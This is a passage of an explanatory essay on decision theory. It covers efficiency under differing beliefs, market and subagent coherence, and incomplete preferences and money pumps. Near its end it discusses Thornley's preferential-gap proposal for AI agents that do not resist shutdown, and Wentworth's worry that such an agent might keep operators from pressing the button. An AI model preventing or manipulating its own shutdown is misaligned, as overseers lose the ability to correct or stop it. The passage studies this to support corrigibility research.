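Critch notes that the result does not determine the initial weights, and that a robot that serves Alice alone is efficient too. He also notes that some efficient policies would leave one party worse off than walking away from the deal, and that the derivation assumes Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. The usual exception for zero weights applies to the version by Critch and Russell, which defines efficiency in the strong sense, but not to Critch's own, which uses the weak sense.

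### Is a bet an improvement?

Gilboa and colleagues deny that a bet like the one over the cake makes people better off in the sense that matters for Pareto dominance. They compare it with a trade of fruit. Mary and John each have a banana and a mango. Mary likes bananas twice as much as mangos and John has the opposite taste, so she trades her mango for his banana. Ann and Bob, who have a dollar each, instead bet on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann thinks the chance is two thirds, and Bob thinks it is one third.

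The mathematics is the same for oil prices as for fruit. But unlike Mary and John, who differ in what they like, Ann and Bob disagree about a fact, so they cannot both be right. Their interests conflict, since each wants the other's dollar, and they agree to the bet only because they disagree about the facts. Mongin called this "spurious unanimity". In an earlier paper by Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, two gentlemen agree to a duel because each is 90 per cent sure of winning. Each would flee if he thought his chance of dying was above 20 per cent, so if they shared the same belief about the outcome, whatever it was, at least one of them would flee.

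Disagreement alone does not make a trade spurious. Ruth, who thinks her start-up has a 90 per cent chance of success, asks Tom to invest $100,000. Tom puts the chance at 10 per cent but thinks the possible return of millions is worth the risk. If Tom shared Ruth's optimism, he would be even more willing to invest, so one belief could justify the deal for both.

Gilboa and colleagues build their definition on this difference. One option *no-betting Pareto dominates* another if it meets two conditions:

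- Everyone whom the change affects strictly prefers it, given their own beliefs.
- There is some single probability distribution under which all of them would prefer it.

Nobody has to hold the second condition's shared belief or think it likely to be true. The bet over the cake fails this condition because no single probability of red would make both Alice and Bob prefer the bet to splitting. If *p* is that probability, Alice prefers the bet only if 30*p* > 20, so *p* must be above two thirds, while Bob prefers it only if *p* is below one third.

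Another of their theorems explains the failure in terms of weights. Some shared belief justifies the change if and only if, for every way of weighting the people involved, the change raises the weighted sum of their utilities in at least one state of the world. Under equal weights, splitting the cake gives a sum of 40 and the bet gives 30, whatever the colour. An observer who counted Alice and Bob equally would therefore prefer the split without knowing anything about the cake.

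This definition has drawbacks. It counts fewer changes as improvements, so more allocations count as efficient. The theorem that competitive markets lead to efficient allocations still holds, but the converse, that markets can support every efficient allocation after suitable transfers, does not. The relation is also not transitive, since two justified changes in a row can add up to one that no shared belief justifies. However, no sequence of justified trades that only redistribute existing money can add up to a pure bet.

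The strongest reply on behalf of Critch and Russell is that they want an arrangement the parties will accept. They hope that companies or nations will share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build rival ones, and each party will use its own estimates to decide whether to share. To Alice, a robot worth 27 is more attractive than one worth 20, whatever an impartial observer thinks. Critch and Russell concede that the parties must remain willing to honour the contract after its implicit bets are settled. Gilboa and colleagues decline to call betting better than splitting, but they do not claim that splitting is better, and they take no position on whether governments should restrict speculative trade.

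Even the link between betting and disagreement depends on expected utility. *Betting under Common Beliefs* (Beißner, Boonen and Ghossoub, 2026) studies risk-averse agents who share the same beliefs and whose total wealth is certain. If they all maximise expected utility, no efficient allocation involves betting. If one of them distorts the probabilities, for instance by giving unlikely extremes too much weight, an efficient allocation can involve betting. The paper interprets the distortion as a failure to pursue one's own interests, and considers how a planner might reduce it by teaching statistics.

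### Fairness across outcomes

Scott Garrabrant has a different objection to fixed weights, which applies even when everyone has the same beliefs. Garrabrant defends agents that care about how evenly a policy serves their different interests across all possible outcomes. In Garrabrant's example, a married couple, Alice and Bob, are choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, but Bob has a stronger preference for Boston, so they would move to Boston if these were the only options. But Bob has an 80 per cent chance of a job offer in California, which would be much better for him and about as good as Boston for Alice. They decide to move to California if he gets the offer and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because Bob already does so well in most of the outcomes.

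Garrabrant calls an agent *geometrically rational* if it ranks lotteries by a geometric average of the expected utilities of its different interests. An agent with two equally weighted interests maximises the product of their expected utilities, as in Nash bargaining when both sides get zero without a deal. The following numbers fit the story.

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 5 | 1 | 5 |
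| Boston | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| California if offered, otherwise Atlanta | 3.4 | 8.2 | 27.88 |
| California if offered, otherwise Boston | 3 | 9 | 27 |

The couple prefer Boston to Atlanta, but they prefer Atlanta to Boston as a fallback. This violates *independence*, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Under independence, adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options never changes which is better. A weighted sum always satisfies this axiom. Boston beats Atlanta if Alice's weight is less than twice Bob's, and Atlanta is the better fallback if Alice's weight is more than twice Bob's, so no fixed weights produce both preferences.

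The couple's plan is still efficient by this section's standard, and it scores highest if Alice's weight is, say, three times Bob's. But they don't have a single set of weights for all the situations they might have faced.

The usual objection is that such a couple will lose money. If the offer does not come, they have to choose between Atlanta and Boston. They prefer Boston when those are the only options, so it seems they would pay a penny to switch to it. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse, because they still count the outcomes in which Bob got the job, even though they now know that he didn't, and they follow the plan that was fair when they made it. If they never made a plan, they follow the one they would have made.

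Critics have offered several ways to keep the axiom. Some argue that Bob could compensate Alice for moving to Boston, and that if the couple can transfer utility freely at a fixed rate, they should maximise a sum of their utilities weighted by that rate. Garrabrant agrees, but chose an example where the decision is so large that adequate compensation seems unlikely. Others argue that a couple's rule for settling conflicts is not a preference, so the axioms for rational preference don't apply to it. This is harder to defend if one person's competing desires can resemble a couple, as Garrabrant suggests.

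One could also give the couple a utility function that depends on both the city and the facts about the job offer, but it would have to include how likely the offer had been. If the chance had been 5 per cent instead of 80, Boston would have been the better fallback, with the other numbers unchanged. A utility function this detailed describes the couple's choices but doesn't give a fixed rate for trading Alice's happiness against Bob's.

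*Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* uses Garrabrant's idea to suggest that an economy violates independence too, since people who spend money preparing for one event have less influence if that event doesn't happen.

Garrabrant's view has the same difficulty that Nisan acknowledged about past and present beliefs. If the couple must honour the plan they would have made before they knew about the job, they may also have to consider what they would have agreed before they knew who had the stronger preference, or whose career would be in demand. Each earlier starting point can lead to a different fair plan, and the product rule does not select among them.

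## Is being impossible to exploit the same as taking every sure gain?

Nobody can exploit an agent that turns down every offer, but such an agent also misses sure gains. A group of traders that accepts some offers can also avoid all losses while passing up sure gains. Researchers disagree about whether capable groups would keep passing them up.

### The money pump

The pizza eater in Yudkowsky's example had circular preferences over three toppings and paid a penny to end up with the same slice. Someone with these preferences can lose another penny on every round unless they look ahead and turn down an offer they like, or change their preferences.

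Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) calls preferences consistent if they contain no such cycle. An agent with consistent preferences cannot be exploited if it prefers more to less and trades only for things it prefers to what it has. If a series of trades left it with strictly less, it would prefer its starting point to where it ended up, and that preference would complete a cycle. Such an agent may still lack a utility function, because it may have no preference between some options and keep whichever one it has.

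### Two offers refused

Suppose someone offers an agent 1 pepper for 1 mushroom, and later offers it 2 mushrooms for 1 pepper. The agent can answer the two offers in four ways.

| Answers | Change in peppers | Change in mushrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only the first | +1 | −1 |
| Accept only the second | −1 | +2 |
| Accept both | 0 | +1 |

An agent that refuses both offers loses nothing, so nobody can exploit it this way. But accepting both would have left it with one more mushroom and the same number of peppers. Refusing both is the only dominated set of answers in the table.

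An agent with a fixed exchange rate would never refuse both offers. If it values a pepper at more than 1 mushroom, it accepts the first offer, and if it values a pepper at less than 2 mushrooms, it accepts the second. Every possible rate meets at least one of these conditions.

The example comes from Soares (2023), *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, which is based on conversations the two had more than a year earlier. Soares wrote both sides of the dialogue, and Wentworth told him that it didn't misrepresent his views in any important way. A reader objected that the example needs more assumptions, because someone who has no mushrooms can't accept the first offer, and someone who has no use for mushrooms gains nothing from the second. The agent must therefore be able to make both trades and want more of what they yield.

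The agent also has to consider both offers together. Once it has refused the first, accepting the second would mean gaining two mushrooms and losing one pepper, which is not clearly an improvement. Neither refusal is a mistake on its own, and the waste appears only when we compare whole series of answers. An agent that is offered a money pump, by contrast, can go wrong even if there was never a later opportunity.

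### A market that nobody can drain

Wentworth's main example of an inexploitable system without a utility function is a market. He describes it as a committee whose members must all agree, so it makes a trade with an outsider only if no member loses.

Such a market is inexploitable once its members have made every trade among themselves that benefits them. Suppose an outsider could still take some of their goods through trade without making any member worse off. The members could then have made the same exchanges without the outsider and divided up the goods the outsider took, making some of them better off and none worse off, so they would still have had a beneficial trade to make. Before they have made all such trades, an outsider can profit by carrying goods between them and keeping some, as middlemen do.

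In Soares's example, Alice and Bob both own peppers and mushrooms. If *p* and *m* are the amounts a person has, their utilities are

Alice: log₁₀ *p* + log₁₀₀ *m*

Bob: log₁₀₀ *p* + log₁₀ *m*

A logarithm to base 100 is half the logarithm to base 10, so Alice cares more about proportional changes in peppers and Bob about proportional changes in mushrooms. Suppose a mushroom costs 3 peppers. Alice stops trading when one more mushroom is worth three times as much to her as one more pepper. An extra mushroom adds utility in proportion to 1/(2*m*) and an extra pepper in proportion to 1/*p*, so she stops at 6 peppers per mushroom. By the same reasoning, Bob stops at 1.5. (The dialogue gives these two ratios the wrong way round, so the following figures differ from the ones it uses.)

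An outsider now offers the market 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. If one trader owns nearly everything, the decision is effectively theirs.

| Main owner | Holdings before and after | Utility before | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms; then 180,000 and 10,000 | 5.079 + 2.151 = 7.230 | 5.255 + 2.000 = 7.255 |
| Bob | 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms; then 90,000 and 10,000 | 2.239 + 4.301 = 6.540 | 2.477 + 4.000 = 6.477 |

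The market accepts if Alice is rich and refuses if Bob is. The price is 3 peppers per mushroom in both cases, so the price alone does not determine how the market will respond. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth calls the distribution of wealth a hidden state. Trades change who is rich, so two markets with the same prices can behave differently if their past trades were different.

These figures do not yet rule out a utility function over total goods, because the two markets start with different numbers of peppers, and a single agent might also want the extra peppers in one case and not in the other. A better comparison gives the same 60,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms to either trader. Accepting the offer would then raise Alice's utility from about 6.93 to 7.08 but lower Bob's from about 6.69 to 6.54. Alice would accept and Bob would refuse the same offer with the same totals, so no utility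 function over totals fits both choices. The price now differs too, at 1.5 peppers per mushroom if Alice is rich and 6 if Bob is.

Soares replies that nobody claimed a market would have preferences over total goods. The obvious candidate is an agent with preferences over who holds what. Such an agent can accept 60,000 peppers for Alice and refuse them for Bob, and we don't need hidden state to explain its choices once we describe the outcomes fully.

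### Two vetoes and two spare peppers

Wentworth's next example specifies who gains and who loses. The market receives two offers:

- Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms.
- Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms.

Alice vetoes the first trade and Bob vetoes the second, so they keep what they had. If they had accepted both, Bob would have broken even and Alice would have had 2 more peppers. The market can't be exploited, but it has passed up a sure gain. Wentworth concludes that a group of agents is not in general an agent.

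Soares denies this for agents that are good at getting what they want. They would accept both trades, and Alice would then give Bob one of the spare peppers, leaving each of them one pepper ahead. This is a side payment, a transfer the parties arrange between themselves outside the market. Soares expects that capable agents would fight to make such deals possible if someone tried to prevent them.

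The order of the trades matters if Alice and Bob don't trust each other. If Alice's losing trade comes first, Bob can keep his 2 mushrooms and veto the second trade. If Bob's comes first, Alice can keep her 3 peppers and veto the second. Each needs assurance that the other will accept a loss, either from an enforceable contract or because the other has a reason to keep their word.

Soares thinks that sufficiently capable agents could manage without side payments. Suppose Alice and Bob both know that the market is about to receive one of two offers, with equal probability. Under one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, and under the other the roles are reversed. If they agree to accept whichever offer arrives, each expects to gain $499,999.50. Once the offer arrives, the person who would lose a dollar has a selfish reason to veto it. Soares expects them to accept anyway if they follow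 *logical decision theory*, on which an agent chooses as if settling what its decision procedure does in every situation where it is used. Neither person is sure to gain, since one of them ends up a dollar poorer. A policy of vetoing the losing offer therefore counts as wasteful only if we judge it before the offer arrives, as with the bargainer with two menus.

Wentworth also points out that Alice's and Bob's utility functions have no common unit, so "do whatever gives the higher total" is not well defined. Soares agrees that utility functions alone are not enough to combine agents, and says one also needs to know what each agent considers fair. He suggests that some standards of fairness don't depend on the units, such as giving each party a utility halfway between its best and worst deals. A commenter asked whether knowing what a group considers fair is the same as knowing which bargaining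 solution it uses. If it is, the combined agent's utility function depends on the bargaining solution as well as on its members' desires.

### A contract over pizza

Wentworth came to agree with much of this. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which he wrote with a co-author, works out a contract for two people who share a pizza. John and David swap their pizza for another only if both prefer the new one. Their utilities for three of the toppings are:

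| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but their vetoes stop them from swapping to it through anchovy. Under the contract, each gives up one veto in return for the other doing the same.

Suppose half the time John and David have mushroom and are offered anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. If they keep their vetoes, John averages 1.5 and David 2. If they give them up, John averages 2 and David 2.5.

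The exchange can hurt David if his concession comes up more often than John's. Suppose they start with mushroom a quarter of the time and anchovy three quarters of the time. If they gave up both vetoes, David's average would fall from 2.5 to 2.25. They can fix this by randomising when they sign, so that David gives up his veto with probability one third. They then expect anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni instead of mushroom the other quarter of the time. David's average rises to 2.75, and John's rises from 1.25 to 1.5.

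*Why Not Subagents?* argues that a group can keep improving its position with contracts like this until its preferences fit a single utility function, unless bargaining breaks down. It offers this as an intuitive argument and lists several weak points. John and David must agree about how often each offer will come up, because the right probability depends on those frequencies. They also plan ahead when they sign the contract but consider only the pizza in front of them when they trade. That is odd behaviour for one person, although a designer or evolution could produce such a system. If they do look ahead while trading, the value of a pizza changes with the time left and with what they learn about future offers, so they have to commit to a policy, not just a fixed ranking of toppings.

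A charitable funder can face the same problem. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* considers a funder that divides its money between causes because it is unsure which moral outlook is right. Suppose each of two causes gets a fixed budget every year. In the first year, an extra $1 million would achieve 3 units of good in cause 1 and 1 unit in cause 2. In the second year, these figures are reversed. If cause 2 lends $1 million to cause 1 in the first year and gets it back in the second, each cause gains 3 units and loses 1. The essay suggests letting the causes trade funding with each other.

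### When can one agent stand in for a population?

Wentworth supported his claim about markets by citing work in economics on *representative agents*, imaginary individuals whose choices or preferences stand in for those of a whole population. In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv (2018) trace the idea to the nineteenth century and review what economists have proved about it.

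In 1953 W. M. Gorman asked when a population's total demand depends only on prices and total income, however that income is divided. This happens only if each person's spending on each good rises with income at a constant rate that is the same for everyone. Alice and Bob don't meet this condition because, given their utilities, Alice spends two thirds of her money on peppers and Bob spends one third. Moving $300 from Alice to Bob therefore reduces total spending on peppers by $100.

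In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that total demand can lack basic properties that every individual's demand has. One of these is the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, under which a consumer who buys bundle A when bundle B is affordable never buys B when A is affordable. If total demand violates this axiom, no utility function over total goods can explain it.

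Jackson and Yariv ask a different question. They write *V*(*x*, *a*) for the utility that someone with characteristics *a*, such as a level of risk aversion, gets from goods *x*. For private goods, they require the representative's utility from the average allocation to equal the average of everyone's utilities:

*V*(*λ*₁*x*₁ + … + *λ*ₙ*x*ₙ, *ā*) = *λ*₁*V*(*x*₁, *a*₁) + … + *λ*ₙ*V*(*x*ₙ, *a*ₙ)

Here the *λ*s are the population shares and *ā* stands for the representative's characteristics. If we move goods between people without changing the average, the left side stays the same, so the right side must too. This is possible only if an extra unit of a good is worth the same to everyone, however much they already have. Jackson and Yariv prove that *V* must be linear in *x*, which rules out nearly all the utility functions that economists use, including logarithmic utility.

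This is weaker support for Wentworth than the title suggests. The theorem concerns a representative with the same kind of utility function as the people it represents, but a group can have a different kind. Suppose two people share everything they consume, and each has constant relative risk aversion (a measure of how much someone dislikes proportional gambles), 0.2 for one and 0.8 for the other. If they maximise the sum of their utilities, their joint risk aversion is 0.5 when they share one unit and about 0.21 when they share a thousand. Jackson and Yariv count this as a failure of representation because the joint risk aversion isn't constant, but the couple is still maximising a utility function, the sum of their individual ones.

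Markets are *complete* if people can trade claims on every possible contingency, so that they can insure against anything. According to the lecture slides *Lecture 0*, complete markets let economists construct a representative agent, but the distribution of wealth can still affect the aggregate outcome.

Complete markets lead to an efficient allocation, which maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities, with weights that depend on their initial wealth. Suppose Alice and Bob agree to trade and divide their goods so as to maximise the equally weighted sum of their utilities. They then accept an offer exactly when it raises the product of their total peppers and total mushrooms. If all the weight is on Alice instead, a proportional change in peppers counts for twice as much as the same proportional change in mushrooms. Any fixed weights give the pair a single utility function over total goods,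 but that function depends on the weights.

The slides also call complete markets unrealistic. An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, modelled an economy in which households differ, capital markets are incomplete and people can't divide their labour as finely as they like. To explain the model's total employment, consumption and wages by the choices of a single household, they had to give that household a utility function that was unstable or not concave. Economists often have the same problem when they fit a single household to American data. One would expect this if real people can't make all the deals that would let them act as one agent, but missing insurance may not be the only cause, because the model also includes indivisible labour.

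Side payments within each decision may not be enough either. Zeckhauser analyses groups of risk-averse people, such as partners who drill for oil, who can share payoffs however they like but can leave the status quo only if everyone agrees. If the members agree on probabilities and their tolerance for risk rises with wealth at the same constant rate, the efficient group choices follow a single utility function, however they share the payoffs. All other groups will, from almost any starting position, accept some gamble between lotteries even though they would reject each lottery on its own. Each lottery may leave some member worse off however they share it, but a coin toss between two lotteries can favour one member on heads and another on tails. An expected utility maximiser would never accept such a gamble, because a gamble between two options worse than the status quo is itself worse than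 the status quo.

These groups make efficient choices with full use of side payments but still do not maximise the expected utility of their total money. To act as one agent over a series of decisions, they would also have to fix their weights in advance and give up the right to veto each departure from the status quo.

### Systems that never make the deal

Soares's dialogue ends with the two men defending claims about different things. Wentworth points out that the pancreas and the thalamus won't make side deals in ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, whatever anyone proves about ideal agents. He thinks studying such systems, along with bacteria and financial markets, can teach us about intelligence, and that inexploitability describes most humans better than a utility function does. Soares accepts that many existing systems are even worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding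 money pumps. But he considers this a much weaker claim than the one Wentworth started with, and doesn't think it has much relevance to AI alignment.

Wentworth expects the difference because of competition. A system that controls something valuable and can be exploited will attract someone who exploits it. A group that merely misses a gain keeps what it has, so it faces no comparable pressure to change. But missed gains can attract outsiders too, because whoever arranges the deal can ask for a share. *Why Not Subagents?* therefore asks economists who deny that markets have a representative agent why they aren't rich yet. Wentworth imagines insurance-like contracts that commit traders to the necessary side payments. The challenge has some force where contracts are easy to write and enforce, which is not true of organs or bacteria.

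Readers of the dialogue disagreed about how much is left to gain. One pointed out that real markets already use money, which is close to a common unit, and that people rarely trade one good directly for another. The same reader suggested that any business can count as a side deal, since people often produce more together than their time is worth separately.

Another reader doubted that the parts of a mind could coordinate so easily, because a payment between distant parts has to pass through many intermediaries, and each must benefit from its own exchange. A medieval French villager would have had similar trouble sending $10 to a villager in China. A mind might use up the slack in the system to arrange one important deal, but it couldn't arrange every possible deal at once. A third reader wondered whether a system that never turns down free money must be physically small, because its parts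 have to communicate before an offer expires.

Wentworth now accepts Soares's argument for markets of highly intelligent agents, but he still has doubts about how such a system comes to exist. An intelligence that starts as a market of weak agents may become more capable without its component agents ever learning to make these deals. If human values resemble such a market, Wentworth isn't sure he would want his own component agents to become better negotiators, or that the result would faithfully extend his current values.

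## Must an efficient agent be able to compare all its options?

An agent's preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent with a utility function has complete preferences, because any two utilities are either equal or one is larger. Two traders who can veto each other's deals may, as a pair, leave some outcomes unranked, and a single agent can do the same. Philosophers and AI safety researchers disagree about whether an agent with incomplete preferences must eventually pass up value it could have had.

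### Gaps that a small bonus does not close

Having no preference between two things is different from finding them equally good. If Patricia had found her two possible careers equally good, an extra $1,000 for one of them would have settled her choice, but it did not. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield defend incomplete preferences partly by arguing that a finite mind could hardly keep consistent preferences over infinitely many possible outcomes.

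An agent has a *preferential gap* between two options when it prefers neither and would still prefer neither after some small improvements to either one. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses this condition to distinguish gaps from indifference. Without this condition, one could relabel every case of indifference as a gap without making the agent any easier to exploit.

In Thornley's example, an agent cannot compare a Fabergé egg with its long-lost wedding album. Let A be the egg, A− the egg minus a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− and has a gap between B and each of them. A utility function cannot represent these gaps as ties, because A and A− would both need the same utility as B, and therefore as each other, even though the agent prefers A. *Why Not Subagents?* calls this pattern *strong incompleteness* and argues that preferences without cycles or strong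 incompleteness always fit a utility function.

### Four rules and two decision trees

In what we will call the losing tree, an agent that holds A can swap it for B and, if it does, can then swap B for A−. An agent that accepts every swap unless it prefers what it already has will go from A to B to A−, and will have paid a dollar for nothing. Bales and colleagues describe an endless version, in which the agent swaps A for B, pays ten cents to improve B slightly, swaps the improved B for A, and starts again.

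In the winning tree, the agent starts with A−. Someone offers to swap A− for B and, if the agent accepts, offers to swap B for A. The table shows which options the agent can end up with under four rules.

| Rule | Losing tree (A, then B, then A−) | Winning tree (A−, then B, then A) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any swap that isn't for something worse | A− | A |
| Swap only for something strictly better | A | A− |
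| Never take anything worse than an option already turned down | A or B | A−, B or A |
| Pick a plan whose outcome no other plan beats, and follow it | A or B | B or A |

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth interprets a missing preference as a wish to keep what one has, so the agent swaps only for something strictly better. This rule prevents the loss, because the agent refuses B and keeps A. But the agent also refuses B in the winning tree, so it never gets the chance to move on to A. The rule also requires a starting point. A reader asked what the agent would choose if it held neither option, and how close a pizza has to be before the agent counts as having it. Wentworth answered that the preferences alone do not determine the choice, which depends on how the system works inside.

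Thornley proposes that an agent never take an option worse than one it has already turned down. In the losing tree, the agent may swap A for B, but it then refuses A− because it has given up A. An agent that started with B could accept A−, so the rule makes behaviour depend on history. The rule doesn't help in the winning tree, where an agent that keeps A− has not yet turned down anything better.

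An agent that plans ahead can avoid both failures. It lists the outcomes it can reach, discards any that are worse than another, picks one of the rest and sticks to its choice. This rules out A− in both trees. In the winning tree, the agent has to accept B and may then keep it or go on to A. Thornley later defended a rule of this kind under the name "Caprice Rule".

Thornley proves that an agent following the history-dependent rule never has to choose against its own preferences, if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee both the offers and its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between X and Y, and the rule excludes X because X is worse than A. If Y were worse than X, then by transitivity Y would also be worse than A. The agent would have foreseen that both were worse than A and would have kept A. Since it turned down A, Y is not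 worse than X.

An agent with circular preferences can also escape a money pump by sticking to a plan, but to do so it must at some point refuse a swap that it prefers.

### Is an option you turned down a sunk cost?

Gustafsson argues that rationality requires complete preferences. He accepts that the losing tree is not a *forcing* money pump, since the agent's preferences don't require it to accept either swap. The would-be exploiter may end up having traded B for A. But an agent that accepts both swaps has paid for something it could have kept for free, which Gustafsson considers an irrational series of choices. He also holds that if the agent's beliefs and preferences are in order, an irrational series must contain at least one irrational choice. An agent acts at one moment at a time, so if a requirement ruled out the series but no single choice in it, the agent would never have to do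 anything differently.

Gustafsson argues that the agent's mistake is swapping A for B, not later swapping B for A−. By the time of the later swap, A is no longer available, and having turned it down is a sunk cost. Only the remaining options should matter, and the agent does not prefer B to A−. Gustafsson once thought that swapping A for B was irrational only if the agent went on to accept A−. He now objects that the rationality of a choice should not depend on what the agent does later. On this view, even an agent that accepts B and keeps it has made a mistake, although it does not prefer A to B.

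Anyone who defends the history-dependent rule has to reject the premise about sunk costs. The premise is hard to deny in ordinary cases. Someone who sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive has a worse evening because of money already spent. But the agent in the losing tree gives up nothing by its own standards when it keeps B. It uses its history only to settle a choice that its preferences leave open, which does not seem irrational.

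In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley reaches a similar conclusion from a puzzle about someone who cannot compare a scuba diving holiday with a safari. He argues that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time, and that the link between what we prefer and what we may rationally choose is subtler than most people assume.

Gustafsson's money pump for transitivity assumes completeness, and his arguments for independence and continuity assume both completeness and transitivity. If the argument for completeness fails, these other arguments do not apply to agents with incomplete preferences.

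### Is there a coherence theorem?

Yudkowsky argues that an agent that avoids waste must have a utility function. His best-known examples are agents with circular preferences, which do waste money. The preferences among A, A− and B aren't circular, but they still don't fit a utility function.

Thornley objects to citing von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem for the general claim because the theorem does not involve dominated strategies. The same objection applies to the similar theorems of Savage and of Bolker and Jeffrey. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Thornley traces the error to a 2007 paper in which Stephen Omohundro overlooks completeness and so treats any ranking without cycles as a ranking of every option.

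*Why Subagents?* shows that if an agent's preferences contain no cycles and it has finitely many options, we can number the options so that whenever the agent prefers one option to another, the preferred one has the higher number. For A−, A and B, the numbers could be 1, 2 and 3, or 2, 3 and 1. Both fit the agent's preferences. An agent that maximized the first set of numbers would always choose B over A, and one that maximized the second would always choose A over B, but this agent may choose either.

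Defenders of Yudkowsky's position can stop claiming to have a theorem and rely on money pumps instead. Thornley answers that money pumps for completeness work only on agents that don't follow something like the history-dependent rule, and that a capable agent has every reason to follow it. His claim is about what advanced artificial agents will do, while Gustafsson's is about what rationality requires. Even if Gustafsson were right about sunk costs, a designer could still build an agent that takes its past refusals into account, and nobody could use these trades to drain its money.

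### A planning rule with proofs

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, by Petersen, turns the idea of planning ahead into a precise rule and proves that the rule works in much larger trees. It builds on Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), which argues that rational preferences can be incomplete and intransitive, as long as they contain no cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons that includes a strict preference. Bradley's choice rule discards every option that is worse than another, and then every option exactly as good as a discarded one.

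Petersen's version, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, adds a tie-breaker for choices over time. Among the plans that are acceptable now, the agent picks one that no other such plan beat at an earlier stage. In the losing tree, an agent that has reached B finds both B and A− acceptable. It keeps B because keeping A earlier beat the plan that ends in A−.

If an agent meets Bradley's condition and knows what each choice leads to, its preferences cannot force it into a sure loss, even if it never looks ahead. If it also follows Petersen's rule, it takes every sure gain. This holds both for an agent that replans at each step and for one that predicts its own later choices and reasons backwards from the end. Both results extend to uncertain outcomes, but for the agent that replans, the chance of an event must not depend on what the agent intends to do afterwards.

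The rule might still gradually fill the gaps in the agent's preferences until the agent behaves as if they were complete. Petersen calls this *trammelling* and argues that it does not happen when the agent knows the decision tree. For example, a mule that can't compare hay with water may arbitrarily set off towards the hay. We can then predict that it will end up there, but it still doesn't prefer hay to water.

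In the comments, Wentworth objected that this only moves the trammelling to the start, because the agent picks a plan at the outset and then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen replied that the agent might choose differently if it met the same menu again. Both points seem right. An observer can find a utility function that fits any single run, but no single function fits everything the agent might do, because it always takes A over A− but may go either way in a fresh choice between B and either of them.

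Some trammelling can occur when options appear that the agent did not anticipate. If it has turned down A and unexpectedly has to choose between B and A−, it must take B. But Petersen proves that if the options divide into groups, with options comparable within a group but not across groups, the agent always remains free to choose among the best options from each group. In this example, A and A− form one group and B forms another, so no series of offers involving these three options can force the agent to take A over B or B over A.

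### Would the agent's parts agree to fill the gaps?

*Why Subagents?* also shows that, when there are finitely many options, a committee in which every member has a veto can represent any preferences without cycles. Two members are enough for A, A− and B. One ranks B above A above A−, and the other ranks A above A− above B. They agree only that A is better than A−, so the committee has the same preferences as the agent with gaps.

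*Why Not Subagents?* extends the randomised pizza contract between John and David to any strongly incomplete preferences. B takes the place of anchovy, and the contract keeps B as likely as before but sometimes replaces A− with A. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a single agent with incomplete preferences has the same incentive to complete them as a group does.

Thornley rejected the premise that the system swaps only for something strictly better. An agent that plans ahead never ends up with A− in the winning tree, so the contract cannot improve the outcome. Wentworth replied that real agents rarely know which trades they will be able to make, and that small trees leave out most of the possibilities. Thornley answered that an agent can also plan for uncertain offers, and that an agent unaware that an offer might come has no reason to regret missing it.

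This answer is weaker if a designer, evolution or a training process shapes the agent's preferences in advance. Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer could gain by filling the gaps in a short-sighted agent's preferences. But this does not show that capable agents would fill their own gaps, which the coherence argument was supposed to show.

The dispute matters in practice because Thornley wants to use preferential gaps to build AI agents that do not resist shutdown. An agent with complete preferences will usually prefer either an early shutdown or a late one, which gives it a reason to press the shutdown button or to stop others from pressing it. An agent that was exactly indifferent would have no such reason, but any small change in what it could achieve would give it a preference again. A preferential gap, unlike indifference, can survive such changes. Thornley's proposed agent has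 preferences among courses of action that end in shutdown at the same time, but gaps between those that end at different times, so that it will not give anything up to make shutdown more or less likely.

Wentworth worried that an agent following Petersen's rule might settle on a plan in which nobody presses the button and then prevent its operators from changing that. Petersen replied that Thornley's proposal includes further conditions meant to rule this out, but had not yet worked out how they would combine with the rule. Thornley also acknowledges that such an agent may not mind losing the gaps in its preferences. If it has no preference between A and B, it has no objection now to a change that would make it prefer A and choose it over B.

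### A dollar in one of two opaque boxes

With complete preferences, the different ways of checking a gamble for waste rarely conflict. When preferences have gaps, they can conflict, as shown by an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare that Bales and colleagues discuss at length. You have a gap between A and B that a dollar does not close. Someone tosses a coin to decide which of two opaque boxes gets A and which gets B, then adds a dollar to the right-hand box while you watch. You can take one box. A+ and B+ are the prizes with the dollar added.

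| | A is in the right box | B is in the right box |
|---|---|---|
| Take the right box | A+ | B+ |
| Take the left box | B | A |

The right box seems better by a dollar because it offers an even chance of A+ or B+, while the left box offers an even chance of A or B. But however the coin landed, you would have no preference between the boxes if you could look inside.

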